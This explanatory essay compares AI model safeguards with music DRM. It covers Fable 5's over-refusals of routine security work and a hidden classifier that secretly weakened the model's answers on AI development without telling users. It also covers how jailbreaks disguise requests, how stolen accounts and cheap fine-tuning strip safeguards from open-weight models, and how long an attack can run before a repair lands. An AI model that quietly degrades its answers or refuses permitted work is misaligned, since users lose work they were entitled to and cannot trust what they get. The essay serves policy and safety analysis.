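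Attackers also learn from the provider: when a classifier blocks a request, they know that wording failed and can try another. They learn the same thing from a notice that a weaker model has answered.

### The safeguard that users could not see

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it tried to withhold this information for one kind of request. If a classifier detected work on cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, the system weakened Fable 5's answer without telling the user. Goldman reports that Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards.

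Anthropic explained the secrecy in a statement reprinted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust enough takes time. A hidden safeguard can cover a narrower range of requests, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives.

This is sound as a security argument, because an attacker who can't tell a blocked answer from a poor one learns much less from each attempt. But honest users can't tell them apart either, so they have no reason to report a false positive or take the question to another model. The limit may have affected only 0.03% of traffic, but anyone who got a disappointing answer about AI research could suspect that Anthropic had weakened it.

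Anthropic also had a commercial interest in this restriction, because it hindered competitors, among others. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for its own AI research while promising to sabotage anyone else who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy would help those who dismiss AI safety as an excuse for monopoly.

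Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". But *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, accepted the visible filters on cybersecurity and biology. It said that the filters could be frustrating, but that Anthropic was within its power to impose them and consistent in doing so.

Anthropic apologized within about a day and made the safeguard visible. Flagged requests now went to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as did flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology. The company warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers, which is expected if its original reasoning was right. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to stop restricting AI development altogether.

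### Why a license is easier to check

When a customer pressed play, Windows Media had to check whether the license had a genuine signature, whether it had expired, and whether any plays were left. Two computers with the same license and the correct time would get the same result. Mistakes happened, for example when a PC had the wrong date, but someone could find and correct the cause without giving access to anyone who had not paid.

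Microsoft and the record labels could make the test exact because they left out fair use. US copyright law allows some copying as fair use, depending partly on its purpose, but a license has no place to record a purpose. A teacher who wanted a few seconds of a song for a lesson would be refused, just like someone copying it for friends. DRM therefore also had false positives of a kind, but they came from its rules, so a more accurate program would not have removed them.

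An AI provider could avoid the question of purpose in the same way, by blocking a whole subject. Anthropic more or less did this with biology when it launched Fable 5. For most subjects, that would reduce the model's usefulness too much, so the provider has to judge which requests are harmful.

### One request from two people

A programmer who wants to find the security flaws in her software before releasing it might give a model the code and ask it to look for weaknesses. Someone planning to break into a company could send the same request about the software that company uses. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gave this overlap between legitimate and malicious requests as a reason for broad safeguards.

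The same answer can be equally valuable to a defender and an attacker. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security. Anthropic told OpenBSD's maintainers about the flaw, and they fixed it. Before the fix, an attacker with the same answer could have remotely crashed any machine running OpenBSD.

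Suppose that 999 out of every 1,000 people who send the programmer's request are honest and one is an attacker. If the requests are identical, a classifier given only the text must treat them all alike. More training cannot help, because the text contains no difference to learn. Earlier messages in the conversation may contain clues, but an attacker can invent a convincing background.

Whether the provider should block the request then depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the request is harmful, H the cost of answering a harmful request, and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is better on average if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means

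p > C / (C + H)

If answering an attacker is 1,000 times as bad as blocking an honest user, the provider should block any request with a probability of harm above 1 in 1,001. It would therefore block all 1,000 people in the example, 999 of them by mistake. Sending them to a weaker model instead does less harm to honest users, so C is smaller. That lowers the threshold and justifies flagging even more harmless requests.

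H includes only harm that the attacker could not have done anyway, as on Anthropic's severity scale. Nobody can measure H or C precisely, so two companies with equally good classifiers could reasonably set very different thresholds.

Providers also look for details that suggest whether a request comes from a defender or an attacker. For example, Anthropic's rules for Fable 5.1 distinguish between source code and compiled programs. Someone who wrote a program has its source code, while an attacker often has only the compiled version that the company sells. This distinction doesn't help with open-source software such as OpenBSD, because anyone can download the code. Anthropic still blocks requests to turn a flaw into a working attack. It expected users of its programming tool, Claude Code, to see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than under the previous rules.

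### Why repairs add false positives

Many jailbreaks disguise a harmful request as a harmless one. To stop such a jailbreak, the provider has to block more of the requests that resemble the disguise, including some that really are harmless, like the routine coding requests that the repaired Fable 5 flagged. If the next attacker uses a different disguise, the next repair will restrict some other kind of legitimate work.

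A provider is under less pressure to loosen its safeguards afterwards than it was to tighten them. A jailbreak may come with a detailed report and, in the case of Fable 5, a government order, but a programmer whose harmless request is blocked may use another model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. Perla's company benefits when customers use several models, but the complaint was common.

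Security professionals had complained since the launch. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads an offensive security research team at IBM, said that Fable 5 rejected anything even tangentially related to cybersecurity, including requests to read a blog post. Another security expert, Matt Suiche, found that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards, SC Media reported. Anthropic has since reduced such mistakes, so the tightening can be reversed, but only with separate work.

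### Asking who the customer is

If the text of a request doesn't show whether the sender is an attacker or a defender, the provider needs to know something about the sender. OpenAI and Anthropic now check security professionals' identities and give those they approve a model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI added more permissive levels to its program in April 2026, after some security partners complained that its models sometimes refused requests with both good and bad uses, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

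OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the levels differed that May. A user asked for code to demonstrate a published vulnerability, which a defender might need to test a fix. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refused and suggested safer checks, while the version for verified defenders wrote the code. When the user asked to test the code on a live system, the defenders' version also refused, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which requires stronger verification, went ahead. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, so it was not much more capable than the other versions.

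Anthropic has three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes:

| Level | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Analyzing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Breaking into systems with the owner's permission | Two weeks, though demand has made it longer |
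| Specialized Access | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None, and the US government takes part in the review |

Individuals must show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations provide their registration details and, for the higher levels, evidence such as professional certifications or past test reports. Extortion and the mass destruction of data remain forbidden at every level.

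Verification brings back something like the license check, because a system can determine exactly whether an account belongs to an approved customer. People still have to judge the customer's purpose, but they can do that once, over several days and with documents, before the customer sends any requests. Classifiers still check the requests against the limits of the customer's level, and Anthropic warns that the classifiers will sometimes block permitted work.

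In the invented example, 999,000 of the million requests are honest and 1,000 come from attackers. Suppose that 90% of the honest requests and 1% of the attackers' requests come from verified accounts. If the provider answers only verified accounts, it blocks 99,900 honest requests, instead of the 999,000 it would block by refusing every request, but it also answers 10 harmful ones.

An attacker could get verified access by deceiving the reviewers or stealing an account. A stolen account may be more useful than a jailbreak, since the thief can ask directly and get full-quality answers. Anthropic therefore requires Defense Access customers to replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use to connect to Claude, at least every seven days. If thefts are spread evenly over that period, a stolen key works for 3.5 days on average, even if nobody notices the theft. Microsoft's engineers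 had proposed the same precaution for the black box in their patent. Anthropic will stop accepting API keys for Defense Access on December 15, 2026, and already refuses them at the two higher levels.

Verification also gives AI companies considerable power over who gets the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that access to models had become a competitive advantage in cybersecurity, alongside talent and data. A shop selling Windows Media songs had little reason to turn away anyone who could pay, but Anthropic rejects some honest applicants. An early October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said the company considers the laws where an organization operates and is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

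New security testing companies may also struggle to get Red Team Access. A small firm without an established accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Until it has them, it must compete with firms that can use a less restricted model. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the new application.

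## What an update cannot take back

An AI provider can refuse a customer's next request, but it cannot take back an answer it has already given. Microsoft had the same problem with songs. A new IBX stopped FairUse4WM from unlocking more of them but did not affect the copies people had already made.

### One copy is enough

Those copies could reach people who had never cracked anything. Biddle, England and colleagues (2002), in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, explained how this happens. All four worked for Microsoft, and one of them, Marcus Peinado, was a co-inventor of the replaceable black box. By "darknet" they meant all the ways in which people share copied files, from swapping discs with friends to using file-sharing networks. They made three assumptions about it:

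- Some of the people who get any widely sold item will have it in a form they can copy.
- People will copy it if they can and if it interests them.
- Fast connections link these people to each other.

A protection system is likely to leak anything popular, even if hardly anyone can break it, because one person who does can share copies with everyone else. Suppose one customer in a million can defeat the protection on a film. If a million people buy the film, the chance that at least one of them can do it is 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000, or about 63%. With ten million buyers, it is over 99.99%.

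The engineers knew that DRM companies both planned for repairs and tried to confine each break to one computer, but neither measure affects a file that has already lost its protection.

A leak matters more the faster copies spread. Biddle and colleagues wrote that even sophisticated DRM would be useless if everyone could get any file instantly, while even weak DRM would work well if people could share only within small, isolated groups. Lawsuits had slowed copying by closing central servers and Napster, which relied on a central index, but the engineers expected sharing among friends to continue. They concluded that a shop would probably earn more by selling unprotected files, because a locked song is a worse product than the free copy it competes with. The record labels reached the same conclusion about five years later.

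### Jailbreaks and answers

A DRM update can stop a cracking tool from working, but people can still share the songs they have already unlocked with it. Similarly, the provider of a hosted AI model can block a published jailbreak, but anyone who used it to get instructions for making a poison still has them and can pass them on.

However, the engineers limited their argument to goods that thousands or millions of people buy, and left out military and industrial secrets, which few people ever hold. Dangerous AI answers are more like those secrets, because most people have no use for them and someone planning an attack has good reason not to post them online. A leaked answer will probably spread much less than a leaked song. But it can do harm without spreading if the person who asked for it uses it.

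The darknet argument fits open-weight models much better. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download, run and copy for others, so it spreads like a song file.

### Models that nobody can recall

The AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in its 2025 report that jailbreaks of open-weight models "can't be patched", because the developer no longer hosts the model. AISI's experts took about 20 minutes to develop a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model, compared with five hours for a well-defended hosted one. People with their own copy may not need a jailbreak, because they can run the model without its safety classifiers and cheaply remove its refusal training.

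Some open models have little protection to begin with. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models of mid-2026, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, lists the options that are "lost permanently" when a developer releases a model's weights: detecting misuse, improving the safeguards, controlling who has access and withdrawing the model. Anthropic relied on several of these when it suspended and repaired Fable 5. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but the old one keeps working, as every DVD did after CSS was broken.

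People have good reasons to want open models anyway. A company can run one on its own computers without sending data to anybody, and researchers can study its internal workings. Users know that the provider can't change or withdraw the model, though this also means the provider can't repair it.

A stolen model would be in the same position. In 2025 Anthropic thought it unlikely that a thief would remove its model's safeguards and make the result widely available, partly because it expected to find out and shut the copy down. Shutting it down might work against a public website offering the model, as lawsuits worked against Napster. It would work less well against people who passed the files to each other, and a government that stole the model for its own use would have no reason to advertise it.

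### Safeguards meant to survive release

Since nobody can repair an open model after it is released, researchers have looked for safeguards that are hard to remove. One idea is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms associated with dangerous biology, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder filter used a classifier to keep some harmless documents that the strictest one removed. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

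The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on selected material. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added after the main training, usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text.

But a filtered model could still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, helped prevent this. None of the defenses that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it such information.

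Even 10,000 steps of fine-tuning are cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimated that a run of that length takes about 10 hours on one high-end chip. At $5 an hour, that costs $50. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a language model, and many people have neither the text nor the skill.

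Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own experiments on protein language models, which learn patterns in proteins much as other language models learn patterns in text. Developers usually release these models openly, and some already leave certain viruses out of the training data because the models might help someone design a dangerous virus. The researchers trained models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

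Filtering worked better on larger models. In one test of predicting the effects of mutations, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones on viral proteins between the smallest size and the largest, but 99% as much on other proteins. Fine-tuning then restored what the filter had removed, at a cost of about $80 for the largest model.

That is very little compared with the cost of training. By a standard estimate, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The largest model had 3 billion parameters and saw about 315 billion tokens:

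6 × (3 × 10^9) × (315 × 10^9) ≈ 5.7 × 10^21 operations

Restoring the lost ability took between 1.4 × 10^19 and 2.4 × 10^19 operations, which is less than half of one percent of that.

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) questioned whether filtering was why the *Deep Ignorance* models resisted fine-tuning. They argued that removing information does not by itself guarantee that a model will be slow to relearn it.

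Filtering should still stop people who simply download a model and ask it questions. An attacker with a little money also needs the right data and the skill to fine-tune the model. Someone who already has a good collection of dangerous material needs the model less. Filtering is less promising against cyberattacks, because a model that learns to write and debug software also learns much of what it needs to find flaws in it.

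Other researchers are trying to confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model, which the developer can remove before release. The developer could then keep the complete model for vetted users and publish the model without that part.

### How long before an open model catches up

Repairing a hosted model's safeguards keeps a dangerous ability from attackers only until they can download another model that has it. How long that takes depends on how far open models trail the best hosted ones.

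*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap in general ability between open and closed models on December 3, 2026. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4. Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, was level with Fable 5. Less than six months after the US government's order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, anyone could download two models that scored at least as well on this measure.

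Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, reported an average gap of four months in general ability in early 2026. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions, so public scores may overstate open models' ability.

A model with a high general score may not be equally good at every dangerous task. AISI found in July that open models were 4 to 7 months behind hosted models on cyberattacks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the gap at the upper end of AISI's July range. If it stays there, an open model will match Fable 5 on cyberattacks around the turn of the year. This estimate is rough, because AISI warned that open models might not repeat the large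 jump that hosted models made in April 2026.

Suppose a hosted model acquires a dangerous ability 120 days before any open model does. If its safeguards are down 10% of the time, they protect against misuse on 108 of those days. Perfect repairs would add 12 days of protection. Keeping the ability out of open models for another 30 days would add 27, even if the safeguards were still down 10% of the time.

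AISI describes the gap as a window in which defenders can prepare, with help from the best hosted models, before attackers have similar abilities without safeguards. But in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of open releases, pointed out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Open models also help defenders. Clem Delangue, who heads the AI company Hugging Face, said it used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a security breach, and argued that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

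### What an attacker can finish in time

Until an open model catches up, the value of a quick repair depends on how much an attacker can do before it arrives.

In 2006, a subscriber with a 5-megabit-per-second connection could have downloaded 10,000 songs of 4 megabytes each, or 40 gigabytes, in about 18 hours. Microsoft's first patch took nine days, long enough to download 12 such libraries. A faster patch would have protected more of the catalog from a slow downloader, but even a one-day patch would have come too late to protect those 10,000 songs.

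Anthropic argues that short openings are tolerable, assuming that an untrained person building a weapon needs help over weeks or months. If this person needed help on 30 separate days and could get it only on the 10% of days when the safeguards were down, the project would take about 300 days. The person would also have to find a new jailbreak for each opening and avoid a ban throughout. Repairs would make the project much harder, though a patient attacker might still finish it.

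The evidence on this assumption is mixed. The AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments. People need that kind of help repeatedly, which supports Anthropic's view. But the institute also found that models could write complete experimental protocols that worked in a real laboratory. Someone could save such a protocol while the safeguards were briefly broken and follow it after they were repaired.

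Anthropic acknowledged that it offers less protection when an attacker needs only a little guidance or plans a kind of attack that its safeguards do not focus on.

A cyberattack may take much less time. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the two most successful hosted models, with their safeguards switched off, completed the attack in 6 and 7 out of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, an earlier version of the open model that Raschka ranked first, completed it once in 10 attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it.

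The simulation was easier than most real attacks because nobody was defending the network and the attacker started with access to it. Kimi K3 reached only step 17 on average. Even so, a 20-hour task fits within a one-day exposure window, and Fable 5 was available for three days before Anthropic suspended it.

| What the attacker wants | Time needed | What remains after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| A library of 10,000 songs | About 18 hours in the example | Every unlocked song |
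| Help building a weapon, without expert training | Weeks or months, according to Anthropic | The answers obtained so far |
| Control of a weakly defended company network | About 20 hours for a human expert in AISI's simulation | Stolen data, and access until the company removes the intruder |

Someone other than the AI provider may be able to limit the damage from a cyberattack. If an attacker has used a model to find a flaw in a program, the program's maker can fix the flaw, and the attacker can no longer use it against anyone who installs the fix. A record label has no similar remedy for an unlocked song, and defenses against a new disease may take years to develop.

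### Missed sales and mass harm

At worst, a DRM break cost companies money. Biddle and colleagues treated illegal copying as a competitor to legal shops, and a shop loses nothing when someone copies a song they would never have bought. The total could be large, but it consisted of many small losses, so the share of time that protection was down gave a rough idea of the damage. Some AI misuse is similar. If a model's safeguards against writing scam emails are down 10% of the time, scammers get some extra help, and the provider can reduce the total harm by repairing the safeguards faster.

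That share is less informative about the worst kinds of misuse, where a single success could matter more than thousands of failures. Suppose each day that a universal jailbreak is public carries a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone uses it for a catastrophic attack that would otherwise have failed. If jailbreaks are public 10% of the time, the chance of such an attack is about 0.4% a year, or 3.6% over ten years. Halving the time that jailbreaks are public would roughly halve the risk. A government might refuse to accept a 0.4% chance of mass deaths, even though a record label could easily accept the same chance of losing a year's sales.

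The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and nobody has a reliable one to replace it. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that real-world statistics could not support an estimate of the risk, and that nobody had yet shown that AI could help people build and use such weapons. It therefore aimed to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to a weapon, without promising to block every path. When it forecast how often public jailbreaks would be available, it was predicting how well its safeguards would work, not deriving a rate from a judgment of how much harm would be acceptable.
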